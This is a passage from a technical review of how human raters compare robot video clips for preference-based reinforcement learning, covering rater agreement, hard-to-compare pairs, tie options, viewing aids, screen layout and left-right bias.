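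Wang and colleagues also refined the instructions for both kinds of pair after pilot sessions and showed raters worked examples first. For the question about shape, they selected pairs in which one video, by their own measure, distorted the scene at least twice as much as the other. The kappa of 0.86 therefore shows that people agree about clear differences, and would probably have been lower on random pairs. Raters were also very consistent, repeating their answer in 81 of 82 cases for single videos, 95 of 100 for routes and 56 of 60 for shape.

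### Examples, rules and filters

Better instructions and filtering can also bring crowd workers' answers closer to those of experts. Yuan and colleagues tested this while building their crowd platform, using a driving task in which a car turns left across traffic. Experts labelled 300 segments, and five crowd workers per condition each annotated 100. The first condition gave workers only the task description, the second added five examples that the experts had analysed in detail, and the third also filtered the answers. Accuracy improved with each addition, reaching 98% agreement with the experts in the third.

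The researchers filtered the labels by mixing in a few questions with known expert answers and discarding labels that fell below a set accuracy. The 98% therefore partly reflects selection, because they used agreement with experts both to choose the labels and to judge them. It is still useful for a project that can discard some of its labels, but it doesn't show how well an average worker performs.

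The platform's instructions rank the criteria instead of leaving raters to weigh them. When the clips show walking robots, a robot that walks normally beats one that has an abnormal gait or is about to fall, even if the clumsy robot travels further. If both walk normally, the one that travels further wins. If both have trouble, the one that stays upright longer or gets further wins. Raters may answer "equal" only when neither robot wins under these rules. Such rules remove one source of disagreement, but the answers reflect the experts' priorities more than the raters' own.

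In the left-turn task, agents trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for synthetic labels and 53% for a hand-written reward. Results on two other driving tasks were closer. Agents also learned to play Qbert about as well from crowd labels as from the true score, and better than from synthetic labels, whereas human labels had failed on this game in 2017. Workers had played the game for at least ten minutes before judging, twice the 2017 minimum. But the agents learned from recordings of competent play, so they didn't have to discover the later stages of the game themselves.

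Screening can raise agreement between raters too. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, five professional annotators did several rounds of calibration until their agreement stopped changing. The researchers then calculated kappa on 1,000 separate pairs. They also hid check pairs among the questions and removed all data from anyone who failed them. The resulting kappa measures agreement within a trained team, and new raters might agree much less.

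### Why the figures can't be ranked

The table sets the four main studies side by side.

| Study | Judgement | Raters per item | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Better example of standing, walking or running | 50 | Left, right, tie, can't tell | Kappa 0.1 to 0.45 |
| Dong and colleagues | More of one attribute | 3 | Left, equal, right | All agree on 72% to 84% |
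| Yuan and colleagues | Better driving | Compared with experts | Left, equal, right | Up to 98% match |
| Wang and colleagues | Steady camera, same place, stable shape | 10 | Two options | Kappa 0.83 to 0.87 |

The tasks and measures differed, so these results don't show that research assistants are twice as reliable as an online crowd. The assistants' questions were narrower and had only two answers, and some of their pairs were easy by design. Metcalf and colleagues' raters judged pairs on which several copies of a reward model disagreed, from an agent that at first could do nothing. The 98% is a match rate with experts and doesn't directly measure how often workers agreed with each other.

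The share of pairs on which three raters all agree can be converted to a kappa if they must choose left or right. If that share is 86%, two random raters agree on about 91% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.81 when both answers are equally common. Dong and colleagues' result for humanness without ties is therefore close to the *StrideWorld* figures. This conversion doesn't work with ties, which the kappas in the walker study include.

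Comparing two kappas can be misleading even when they come from the same raters. In *VABench* (2026), three annotators checked recorded runs of AI systems against nine criteria. On one criterion, all three agreed in 97.41% of cases, and kappa was 0.723. On another, they all agreed in only 87.38% of cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.797. The first kappa is lower because nearly all the runs met that criterion. The *WorldMark* records contain only totals for each rater, which aren't enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa.

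## Pairs that are hard to compare, and what the answer options do

In the studies of agreement, raters differ more on some pairs than on others. A pair can be hard to compare because the clips look almost the same, or because they show different parts of a task, such as a neat reach for a door handle and a rough pull on it. The effect of such a pair on the data depends partly on whether the rater can call it a tie or must choose one clip.

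### Nearly identical clips

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters' answers matched the benchmark's reward when two segments had similar returns. The researchers did the rating themselves and knew the tasks well. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips (50 time steps) of simulated robots and picked the one that better achieved the goal, giving 60 answers for each level of return difference. Their answers matched the reward less often as the difference shrank.

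Mu and colleagues published the match rates only as a plot, without exact values. With 60 answers, a measured rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 82%, which is too wide to show how large a difference people need to judge reliably. Newcomers might also need a larger difference than the researchers did. Similar pairs probably take longer to judge, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but Mu and colleagues report no times.

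The program that selects pairs can make the problem worse. Many choose the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. Mu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this rule favours segments with similar returns. This happens because the Bradley-Terry formula is steepest where it gives a probability of 50%. In the table, one copy of the model underestimates the difference in return by 1, one estimates it correctly and one overestimates it by 1.

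| True difference | Predicted chance that the better segment wins | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27%, 50%, 73% | 46 points |
| 2 | 73%, 88%, 95% | 22 points |
| 4 | 95%, 98%, 99% | 4 points |

The copies are equally uncertain about the rewards in every row, but their predictions differ more than ten times as much in the first row as in the last. The proof relies on this equal uncertainty. In practice, copies of a model also disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, so the rule will select some pairs with large differences too.

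Mu and colleagues' remedy starts before anyone gives an answer. The agent first practises a range of skills, distinct ways of moving that each have their own code, and this training favours skills that lead to different behaviour. The program then scores each candidate pair:

score = (1 + G) × (1 + U)

G is the gap between the predicted returns of the two skills and U is the disagreement between the reward models, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement scores 2 if the predicted returns are equal and 4 if the gap between them is also at its maximum.

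The test used a synthetic labeller that guesses whenever the returns of the full trajectories behind two segments differ by no more than 30% of the recent average. With the new score, the share of pairs that the labeller could tell apart rose from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged robot and from 33% to 48% for Cheetah. For a four-legged robot, the share rose by only 2 percentage points when walking and 3 when running.

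The test favours the method, because the score is based on predicted gaps in trajectory return and the labeller then checks for actual gaps. Neither depends on whether the difference is visible in a 1.5-second clip. The researchers therefore also rated pairs themselves, 20 in each of three runs per method. Their choices matched the reward more often on pairs chosen by the new score than on pairs chosen by three other methods. They don't mention hiding which method had chosen each pair.

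Pairs that are hard to judge are sometimes more useful than easy ones. In Lee and colleagues' 2021 tests with a four-legged robot, selecting pairs by the reward models' uncertainty produced more ties than other selection rules but also better agents. Their synthetic labeller reported a tie when two returns were close, whereas Mu and colleagues' labeller guessed. Pairs of similar clips may therefore be worth asking about if the rater can call them equal.

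### Clips from different stages of a task

Many robot tasks have stages. To open a window, for example, an arm must grasp the handle and then pull it. In *STAIR*, the researchers compared clips of about one second (20 steps) from such tasks, giving 20 labels per task. They could answer that the first clip was better, the second was better or the two were indistinguishable. All the clips came from a well-trained agent, and the researchers tended to prefer the one from later in the run.

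*STAIR* plots the answers but doesn't report the share judged indistinguishable. With 20 labels, any estimate of that share would be very rough. For example, 4 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 44%.

The raters preferred later clips, which suggests that they had found a rule for comparing different stages and weren't confused. The agent was competent throughout, so the clips differed mainly in progress. The experiment doesn't show how raters would weigh progress against clumsiness.

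The result is also relevant to the two accounts from the delivery studies. A well-trained agent makes few mistakes, so every clip has regret close to zero, and a rater who judged strictly by regret would call most pairs indistinguishable. But raters in the delivery task adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as they would if they judged strictly by regret, and people who judge that way would favour clips that start nearer the goal.

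Comparisons between stages can be wasteful even if raters find them easy. An agent can't learn how to reach from the answer that pulling is better than reaching. If a task has ten equally long stages, only about one random pair in ten shows the same stage twice. *STAIR* includes a proof that, when raters strongly prefer some stages to others, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case grows with the square of the number of stages if pairs are random, but only linearly if both segments always come from the same stage.

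Pairs from the same stage also worked better in a simulation with 100 stages and five possible actions in each. But the simulated agent advanced to the next stage whatever it did. A robot arm can hover beside a handle indefinitely, and labelling pulling as better than reaching rewards it for moving on. Comparisons between stages are therefore probably more useful in practice than in this simulation.

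To find pairs from the same stage, the program estimates how hard it is for the current agent to get from one state to another. It favours pairs whose starting and final states are close by this measure, and also takes into account how much the reward models disagree. The table compares its success rate at opening a door with that of PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm that here selected pairs by disagreement alone.

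| Comparisons | PEBBLE | *STAIR* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 100% |

A synthetic labeller that compares returns gave all these answers. The improvement comes from more useful pairs, since the labeller can't find a pair confusing.

In a second human experiment, the researchers judged whether two clips of about two seconds showed the same stage, with 50 judgements per task. They shuffled the pairs so that raters didn't know which method had chosen them. Raters judged the stages to be the same more often in pairs chosen by *STAIR* than in pairs chosen by PEBBLE. Neither human experiment measured whether people are slower or less accurate when the stages differ. That claim rests on a psychological theory that people divide what they see into separate events and find it harder to compare across the boundaries.

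Short clips make it more likely that the two clips in a pair show different stages of the task. Suppose each run consists of 50 steps of reaching followed by 50 steps of pulling, and a program cuts two clips from such runs at random. With 5-step clips, about 45% of pairs show only reaching in one clip and only pulling in the other. The share falls to 28% with 20-step clips and 6% with 40-step clips. Clips longer than 50 steps always include both stages, but then the rater's answer can't be used to tell which stage decided it.

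### How simulated raters skip, tie and err

Researchers usually test new algorithms with synthetic labellers, so the labellers' rules for difficult pairs affect which algorithms look good. Lee and colleagues set out a widely used set of rules in *B-Pref*, and Cheng and colleagues adopted versions of them in 2024. For each pair, the program works through four steps:

1. If both returns are below a threshold, it skips the pair.
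2. If the returns differ by less than a second threshold, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a segment, either always the one with the higher return or at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
4. It reverses the answer with a set probability, such as 10%.

Another setting imitates raters who mainly remember the end of a clip. Each time step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight. Lee and colleagues tested these departures from perfect labelling one at a time, and acknowledge that none may exactly match human behaviour.

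The skip rule is a poor imitation of "can't tell". In the 2017 pole-balancing task, two fallen poles counted as a tie. With both thresholds switched on, the synthetic labeller could discard that pair instead, because it checks for low returns first. It also reads the rewards directly, so it never skips a pair because a clip is hard to understand.

Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that the thresholds rise with the agent's average return because rewards have different scales in different tasks. The labeller therefore counts larger and larger differences as ties as the agent improves. Human raters may instead start to judge by smaller differences, like the annotator in the shorts-folding study who moved on to wrinkles.

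On the four-legged robot, skipping pairs and recording ties both helped the agent learn. Agents often did poorly when the labeller reversed 10% of its answers or chose at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry errors fall mainly on close pairs, whereas random reversals also affect obvious ones and create labels that no reward function can explain.

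In Cao and colleagues' tests with a button-pressing robot, PEBBLE succeeded 72% of the time with Bradley-Terry labels. Another algorithm, MRN, succeeded 16% of the time with 10% of labels reversed and 2% of the time with 15% reversed, so a few more reversed labels can sharply lower the success rate. The two kinds of error can't be compared directly because the algorithm and the length of training also differed. People who struggle only with similar clips should make errors closer to the Bradley-Terry kind.

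### Ties allowed, discouraged or forbidden

The human studies handle pairs that look equal in different ways.

| Study | Raters | Options if the clips look equal |
|---|---|---|
| *STAIR* | The researchers | "Indistinguishable" |
| Cao and colleagues | Five volunteers | Tie, but discouraged; both returns on screen |
| Mu and colleagues | The researchers | Pick one |
| *PAWS* | Ten outside raters | Pick one |

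Cao and colleagues' volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window. After a short practice round, they answered 400 comparisons in total, 20 at a time. The screen showed each clip's return, so a volunteer who saw no difference could choose the clip with the higher return. The label would then come from the true reward, which nobody has in a real project, so the study can't show how well people choose without that help when they see no difference.

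However, the volunteers didn't always choose the segment with the higher return. In pairs like the earlier example, most preferred the one with the lower return. In the delivery task, too, about a quarter of answers didn't match the return shown on the screen.

In *PAWS*, ten people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs for a button-pressing task and 50 for a door-opening task. The researchers trained ten agents per method, each on one person's 50 answers, so the results vary with differences between people as well as between training runs.

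Forced human choices produced worse agents than synthetic labels on the button task and better agents on the door task. This was true for all eight methods when compared with the researchers' main test, which used 50 synthetic labels. On the button task, for example, one version of the *PAWS* method succeeded 56% of the time with human labels and 82% with synthetic ones. On the door task, it succeeded 86% of the time with human labels and 65% with synthetic ones.

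These differences are hard to attribute to the answers, because even behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded behaviour without fitting a reward, got about 24 percentage points worse on the button task and 26 better on the door task. The clips may have differed between the two tests.

The recorded behaviour in *PAWS* came in equal parts from four agents of different skill. If the human raters saw random pairs from this mixture, about three-quarters of the pairs showed clips from two different agents. A forced choice should do less harm on such random pairs than on pairs that a program selects because its reward models disagree about them.

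None of these studies gave people the same pairs with different answer options, so none directly measured how a tie option affects the labels.

### A forced choice compared with a tie

In an invented example, two clips of a robot arm differ only in elbow height, which does not affect the task. The elbow is one unit higher in the left clip. The reward model has a single weight w for elbow height, so the difference in predicted reward between the clips is w, and the correct value of w is 0.

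Suppose the program collects four answers on pairs like this. If raters answer "tie" each time, the best fit is w = 0. If they must choose and can only guess, the best fit is

w = log(number of "left" answers / number of "right" answers)

| Split of the four answers | Chance | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 3 to 1, either way | 50% | 1.10 or −1.10 |
| 4 to 0, either way | 12.5% | No finite value |

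Forced choices therefore produce the wrong weight 62.5% of the time. When all four answers agree, the loss keeps falling as w moves away from zero, so w keeps moving until a limit on the rewards or the end of training stops it. The error can also affect behaviour, because with w = 1.10 an agent gains 3.3 points of predicted reward for uselessly raising its elbow by three units.

More answers reduce the problem. With 100 guesses, the typical error in w is about 0.2.

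Forced choices also have an advantage, because they can capture small differences that raters would otherwise call ties. Suppose a higher elbow is slightly better and the true weight is 0.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people who must choose will pick the left clip about 57% of the time, even if they feel they are guessing. With 100 forced answers, the fit would recover the 0.3, give or take 0.2, and 400 answers would halve the error. If raters called all these pairs ties, the fitted weight would be 0.

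Forced choices can thus reveal differences that raters aren't sure they see, but only with many answers about similar pairs. Each person in *PAWS* gave 50 answers per task, on all kinds of pairs. With so few answers, a tie option seems safer, provided raters use it when clips look equal and not to save effort.

### Rater error or a different standard

An answer that contradicts the benchmark's reward isn't necessarily a mistake. In Cao and colleagues' window task, the reward depends only on how far the window is open and how close the robot's hand is to the handle, not on whether the movement is smooth or direct. A volunteer who marks down a clip for its clumsy path may therefore disagree with the reward despite having seen everything correctly.

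One example isn't strong evidence of a shared standard, though. If five people guessed on a single pair, three or more would choose the segment with the lower return half the time. Counts over many pairs would be more convincing, but Cao and colleagues don't publish any.

Mu and colleagues interpret the falling match rate as an increase in labelling errors, but the rate could also fall without any errors. For example, a rater might see every detail and judge clips by their return plus a one-point bonus for whichever looks smoother. If smoothness is unrelated to return, this rater's choices always match the reward when the returns differ by two points, but only half the time when they differ by half a point. Repeated pairs would distinguish this rater, who would give the same answer each time, from someone who guesses, but Mu and colleagues don't report any.

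Written instructions can also conflict with the reward. For the walking four-legged robot, Mu and colleagues' instructions put standing upright first, then speed, then the height of the robot's centre. Cao and colleagues describe the reward for the same benchmark task as uprightness multiplied by a speed score that stops rising at 0.5 metres per second, with height not included. If two equally upright robots walk at 0.6 and 0.9 metres per second, their rewards are equal, but a rater who follows the instructions must choose the faster one.

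A tie option helps to separate mistakes from different standards, because raters who see no difference can say so, while those with a different standard will still pick a side. Without a tie option, both groups have to pick a side, and you can't tell them apart from the match rate.

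## Side-by-side videos with and without viewing aids

Repeated pairs can also help show whether a better interface leads to better answers. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) showed one group of raters two plain videos side by side, and another group the same kind of videos with charts, shortcuts and feedback. Each of the 42 raters judged ten repeated pairs, for a total of 420, more than in any study described so far.

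Most earlier studies used clips of one or two seconds, but these clips showed a whole task. A simulated robot arm picked up one of six cans from a table and put it into a bin, which took up to about 8 seconds. The robot succeeded in every run, so raters had to judge how well it did the job.

### What people missed in plain videos

Before designing the aids, Lyu and colleagues had 12 people each compare 36 pairs in a basic interface modelled on the one from 2017. Participants took between 6 and 22 minutes, with an average of 15.4 minutes, or about 26 seconds per pair. They then watched recordings of their screens and explained how they had decided.

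All 12 participants put either safety or efficiency first, but many found it hard to settle on detailed criteria. One participant first thought the robot must not knock a can over, because it might then fail to pick it up. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long, because they didn't know how far the arm usually travelled. When raters change their standards partway through, their early and late answers may contradict each other even if they watched every clip carefully.

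Participants also missed details, such as a minor collision between the can and the table. Several got bored or tired, and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

In the main study, the researchers asked the 21 people who had used plain videos which of 11 features they had overlooked. Eighteen overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force, neither of which a rater can see directly in a video. Eight overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can, and seven overlooked the arm's speed, though both are visible. Nobody overlooked collisions.

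### The four aids

The first viewing aid was a set of buttons for keyframes, which are important moments such as a collision, the pick-up, the release and the can's highest point. Hovering over a button brought up a still image from the camera angle that showed the moment best. Clicking it played that part of the video in a loop. If both runs contained the moment, the two videos looped together, even if the robot picked up the can after two seconds in one video and four in the other.

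The second aid was a chart of how a feature varies across the whole collection of runs, with marks for the two runs on the screen. For each run, the program picks the feature with the largest z-score, ignoring the sign:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the run's value, μ the average over all runs and σ the standard deviation. In an invented example, the arm travels 1.8 metres in one run, the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so z is 3. If no other feature is that far from its average, the rater sees a chart of path length. So the charts draw attention to what is unusual about a run, which isn't necessarily what matters most.

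The third aid was the order in which raters saw the pairs. The program groups runs that are similar in safety, efficiency and quality of movement, and begins with pairs from groups the rater hasn't seen, to show raters the range of behaviour before they settle on their criteria. Later it favours pairs that few people have judged, and takes into account how similar the two runs are, how much raters have disagreed and which combinations of groups the rater already knows.

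The last aid was feedback on consistency. After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the program repeated a pair that the rater had already judged. Raters who gave the same answer saw a message praising their care, and the others saw one suggesting that they take a break and stay attentive. The group with plain videos also judged repeats and saw a progress bar, but received no messages.

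### Slower but more consistent answers

Each version had 21 raters, who judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. The times exclude loading.

| Average per rater | Plain videos | With aids |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Time per comparison | 11.7 s | 16.3 s |
| Self-consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mental workload (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

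Raters with aids were slower and more self-consistent. Both differences are statistically significant, but their sizes are less certain. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 7.6 seconds per comparison for the extra time, and almost zero to about 20 percentage points for the gain in self-consistency.

Workload and confidence did not differ significantly, although with 21 people per group the study could have missed a modest difference. The two groups also gave similar ratings for whether they might have overlooked important details (4.00 and 3.90 on a seven-point scale). Lyu and colleagues suggest that raters may be overconfident, since those with plain videos felt about as sure of their labels as the others but were less consistent. However, a confidence score of 4.81 out of 7 isn't especially high, so it is safer to conclude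 that raters' confidence is a poor guide to their consistency.

Raters with aids found the work less boring, scoring it 4.19 compared with 4.95 without aids. But the reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

Even with plain videos, raters took less than half as long per pair as the 12 people in the first study. Practice may explain part of the difference, since both groups in the main study got faster as they went on, and the first study ended after 36 pairs. The first study's times may also include loading. Familiarity with the clips may have helped too, since all the pairs in the main study came from only 30 runs and each rater saw a typical run about seven times. In a project where the agent keeps learning, most clips are new, and raters would probably be slower and less consistent.

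### Which aid helped?

The aided group received all four aids at once, so the study can't show which of them made the difference. Lyu and colleagues propose testing the factors that set the order of the pairs, such as similarity and familiarity, separately, and the four aids would need separate tests too. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the answers, so there is no direct evidence that the more consistent labels were more useful.

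The charts could raise self-consistency without improving raters' judgement. The program picks the charted features by a fixed rule, so a pair shown twice would normally have the same charts each time. A rater who simply followed the charts would give the same answer both times.

The order of the pairs may have made the repeats easier. Pairs from the start of a session could come up at any of the ten checks, but those from the last block could come up at only one. If the program chose evenly among the pairs judged so far, about 3.5 of the ten repeats would have come from the first 15 pairs, on average. In the aided version, those 15 included the opening pairs, which the program selected so that they would show distinct kinds of run.

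The messages showed raters that the program was tracking their answers, which may have made them pay more attention or try to remember their earlier answers. *Impact of feedback on crowdsourced visual quality assessment with paired comparisons* (Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what feedback does by itself. In that study, 200 crowd workers compared pairs of images with and without messages about whether each answer was correct. Feedback made them faster, and 97% preferred having it, but it didn't significantly change their accuracy. The raters of robot videos became slower, so the extra time probably came from the charts and keyframes rather than the messages.

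*Transforming Video Subjective Testing with Training, Engagement, and Real-Time Feedback* (Rahul, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2026) tested live feedback on people comparing compressed videos. Two groups passed the same training quiz, but only one saw an attention score, which fell when they missed a known difference. This group chose a tie on 3% of pairs, compared with 8% for the group whose scores were hidden. The two groups' final attention scores did not differ significantly.

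Feedback may therefore make people more willing to pick a side without helping them see more. This could matter for the robot study too, where answers were scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so raters could probably choose a tie. A rater who answers "tie" the first time and "left" the second counts as inconsistent, so fewer ties could raise self-consistency even if nobody saw the clips more clearly. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many ties there were.

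### Did the extra time pay?

A comparison with the aids took 39% longer. To find out whether the more reliable answers were worth it, one can convert self-consistency into accuracy and then into information. Suppose that raters have only two possible answers, that they give the right one with probability p, and that errors on the first and second showing are independent. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so the self-consistency c is

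c = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the solution above one half, gives

p = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

A self-consistency of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%, and 0.89 to about 94%. If left and right are equally likely to be the right answer, one answer conveys

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This comes to 0.47 bits for plain videos and 0.68 bits with the aids. Dividing by the time per comparison gives 0.040 and 0.042 bits per second, so the two versions were almost equally efficient.

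Both figures have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the plain group's self-consistency is about 0.72 to 0.86, which corresponds to 0.030 to 0.052 bits per second.

The result also depends on the assumptions, since raters may remember some repeated pairs and repeat their earlier answers, and their accuracy may vary from pair to pair. At the extreme, they might be certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. To produce the observed self-consistency, they would have to guess on 42% of pairs with plain videos and 22% with the aids, and their accuracy would be only 79% and 89%. The table shows how these possibilities change the information per second.

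| Assumption | Plain videos | With aids |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy on every pair | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Same, but both groups remember a fifth of repeats | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Same, but only the aided group remembers a fifth | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Certain or guessing, and the learner knows which | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Certain or guessing, and the learner doesn't know which | 0.022 | 0.031 |

Videos with viewing aids never do much worse than videos without them, and they do clearly better only when the learning program can't tell guesses from real judgements. A fitted reward model falls between the last two rows, because it can learn to predict close to 50% for pairs on which people guess, but only after training on enough such pairs.

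These figures don't account for mistakes that a rater makes both times, so "accuracy" here means only how often raters give their usual answer. The aids may have corrected some of these repeated mistakes, a benefit the calculation would miss. They may also have introduced new ones, for example by making an unusual path length seem important. Allowing for ties would change the figures again, since the formula assumes two possible answers.

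A few extra seconds per comparison matter little if raters spend most of a session waiting for the agent to train, as the students teaching Hopper backflips did. Under the first assumption in the table, each label from the aided version carries about 1.4 times as much information as one from the unaided version.

### Side by side or one after the other

Both groups of raters saw the videos side by side, with one button to play them together and separate controls to play each alone. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often people used each option, so their results can't show whether watching both at once is better.

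There are reasons to expect a difference. For still images, *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) points out that people who see two pictures in turn must rely on short-term memory, while a side-by-side layout forces rapid eye movements between them. It proposes showing both pictures in the same place. With video, eye movements also cause another problem, because someone looking at the left clip can miss a brief collision in the right one.

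However, playing two 8-second clips together rather than one after the other saves 8 seconds, which is more than the 4.6 seconds that the aids added. The saving disappears if raters have to replay the pair to watch the other side. With 1.7-second clips, playing them together saves less time, and raters also have less to remember.

No study of preference-based reinforcement learning seems to have had raters judge the same pairs of clips both side by side and one after the other. In the closest study, *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), participants always watched the clips in sequence, but the medium varied. In the clips, a wheeled robot drives past obstacles and a standing person. Each of 31 participants judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the person's viewpoint. They had to choose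 one clip and could not replay either.

People gave the same answer in two media on 67% to 69% of pairs. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface and that researchers should keep it the same throughout. But nobody judged a pair twice in the same medium, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the interface. By the formula above, raters who are right 81% of the time would agree with themselves on 69% of pairs even if the medium made no difference. In the can study, raters with plain videos repeated only 79% of their answers on an unchanged screen.

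The changes in people's answers followed a pattern, which is better evidence of an effect. When answers differed between the two formats, the path people chose in the flat videos tended to be shorter and straighter than the one they chose in virtual reality, and sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they had not controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. The pattern is plausible, though, since a robot passing close by probably feels more intrusive in virtual reality than on a monitor. Participants also reported more confidence in their judgements in virtual reality.

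In *Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs*, Williams, Evdokimov and colleagues compared three ways of showing a clean video and a flawed version of it. Five people marked visual flaws, such as added noise, while viewing the videos side by side, switching between them in one place, or moving a dividing line across a split screen. The participants found about 25% of the flawed pixels with every layout, and for four of the five, the time taken didn't differ significantly between layouts. The side-by-side layout made them scan more of the screen.

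With only five people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. Searching for flaws also differs from judging behaviour. The two videos showed the same scene, so people could switch between them and look for changes at one spot. But when two runs of a robot are compared, almost every part of the picture with the robot in it is different after a few seconds.

An older study is closer to the choice that raters face. In *A Comparison of Subjective Picture Quality Evaluation Methods for Different Television Systems*, Narita and Sugiura (2000) showed pairs of sequences either together on two monitors or one after the other on one. They found advantages and drawbacks in the two-monitor method and concluded that how a pair is shown can affect scores. They recommended showing each pair twice, with the order or positions reversed the second time.

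ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), a standard from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists side-by-side viewing as an acceptable change to two of its rating methods. The standard is for judging picture quality, so it doesn't establish whether the layout suits judgements of behaviour, where the order of events matters as well as their appearance.

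### Starting together, looping and replaying

Two clips that play together should at least start together. The software in *Interaction Techniques for Comparing Video* (Baker, Gutwin and colleagues, 2024) lets users trim each video so that both begin at the same event, and can adjust the playback speeds so that they also end together. For example, this would help a rater compare how two robots grip a can when one reaches it sooner.

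Equal timing can also hide what the rater is supposed to judge. If one robot finishes in four seconds and another in eight, playing both in six makes them look equally fast. Baker and colleagues warn against adjusting the speed when duration matters. In the can study, efficiency was one of the two criteria people put first, so the videos needed to play at their real speeds. The keyframe buttons were a reasonable compromise because they lined up single moments and left the rest of the video unchanged.

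Looping gives raters a second look without any extra clicks. *AbsoluteDegradation* (2026), a study of restored films, played two versions of a clip and the damaged original in sync in a continuous loop. Paid online participants answered 15 questions in a median of six and a half minutes, or 26 seconds per question. That time includes the instructions, so it is an upper limit on the judging time for an unhurried choice. The study did not test clips without looping, so the effect of the loop is unknown.

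Looping a clip could distort judgements of behaviour, though the effect hardly matters for judgements of picture quality. When a short clip restarts, the robot jumps from its last position to its first, and a newcomer might mistake the jump for a fall or a jerk. A brief blank screen between repetitions would probably prevent this.

In a study by Rahul and colleagues, trained participants without live feedback replayed videos an average of 19 times over 60 pairs, compared with 9 times for those who saw their attention score. The margins of error are wide, but the group that replayed more didn't end with better attention scores. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) gave participants unlimited viewing time with the aim of improving accuracy. A test of that idea for clips of behaviour would need to let only some raters replay clips, and compare the two groups' answers and times.

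### Left-right bias

People may favour one side of the screen, especially when they see no difference. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers chose which of several astronomical images most resembled a reference image. They tended to pick images placed closer to the reference, most noticeably when the images were very similar. The researchers suspect that reviewers chose by position when no image seemed a better match. The effect on the project's results was small, and choosing from a row of images differs from comparing a pair, but the same bias could easily affect forced choices between similar clips.

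The harm from raters' bias toward one side depends on how the program assigns clips to sides. Suppose raters who see no difference press "left" 60% of the time. If the program always puts the agent's newer behaviour on the left, the reward model will learn to prefer newer behaviour, and more answers will reinforce that preference. Assigning the sides at random keeps the bias from consistently favouring either behaviour, so it mostly adds noise.

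Showing each pair both ways makes it possible to measure the bias. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference for the left acts like a bonus b added to the difference in reward d:

probability of choosing left = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

If raters choose the left of two equal clips 60% of the time, b = 0.41. If one clip is slightly better, with d = 0.2, they will choose it about 65% of the time when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. The average is 55%, almost exactly the same as for raters without a bias.

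*FVV Live* (2020), a study of video in which viewers can move the camera, showed 30 synchronised pairs twice, with left and right swapped. The 60 presentations took about 16 minutes, or 16 seconds each including the vote. Showing every pair twice is practical for 30 pairs, but for thousands of labels the same effort would usually be better used on new pairs with random sides. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* randomises the sides instead of showing each pair both ways.

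Swapping sides matters more for repeated pairs, because a preference for one side can look like consistency. A rater who always presses "left" without watching has a self-consistency of 100% if the clips come back in the same positions, and 0% if they come back swapped. A rater who guesses but presses "left" 80% of the time would score 68% and 32% respectively. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether the clips stayed on the same sides when pairs were repeated. If so, some of the consistency in both groups may have come from a side preference.

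## Comparing groups of clips instead of pairs

A comparison of two clips yields at most one label. Raters can also save time by making one judgement about many clips. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a tool in which raters pick two groups of clips and say which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

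### From a tree of clips to pair labels

Each round starts with a collection of one-second clips, ideally fewer than 200. The program stretches or compresses time so that similar movements in any two clips line up, then measures how much the movements differ. It merges the most similar clips into groups, then merges those groups into larger ones until all the clips belong to a single tree. The screen shows the tree as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and segments further out represent larger groups.

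When the rater clicks an outer segment, the whole group loads into a second view, which shows the videos of both groups. The rater can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group before choosing. Coloured lines in the tree connect clips the rater has already compared, and grey lines mark suggested new comparisons. The tool hides the predicted rewards so that they don't sway the rater.

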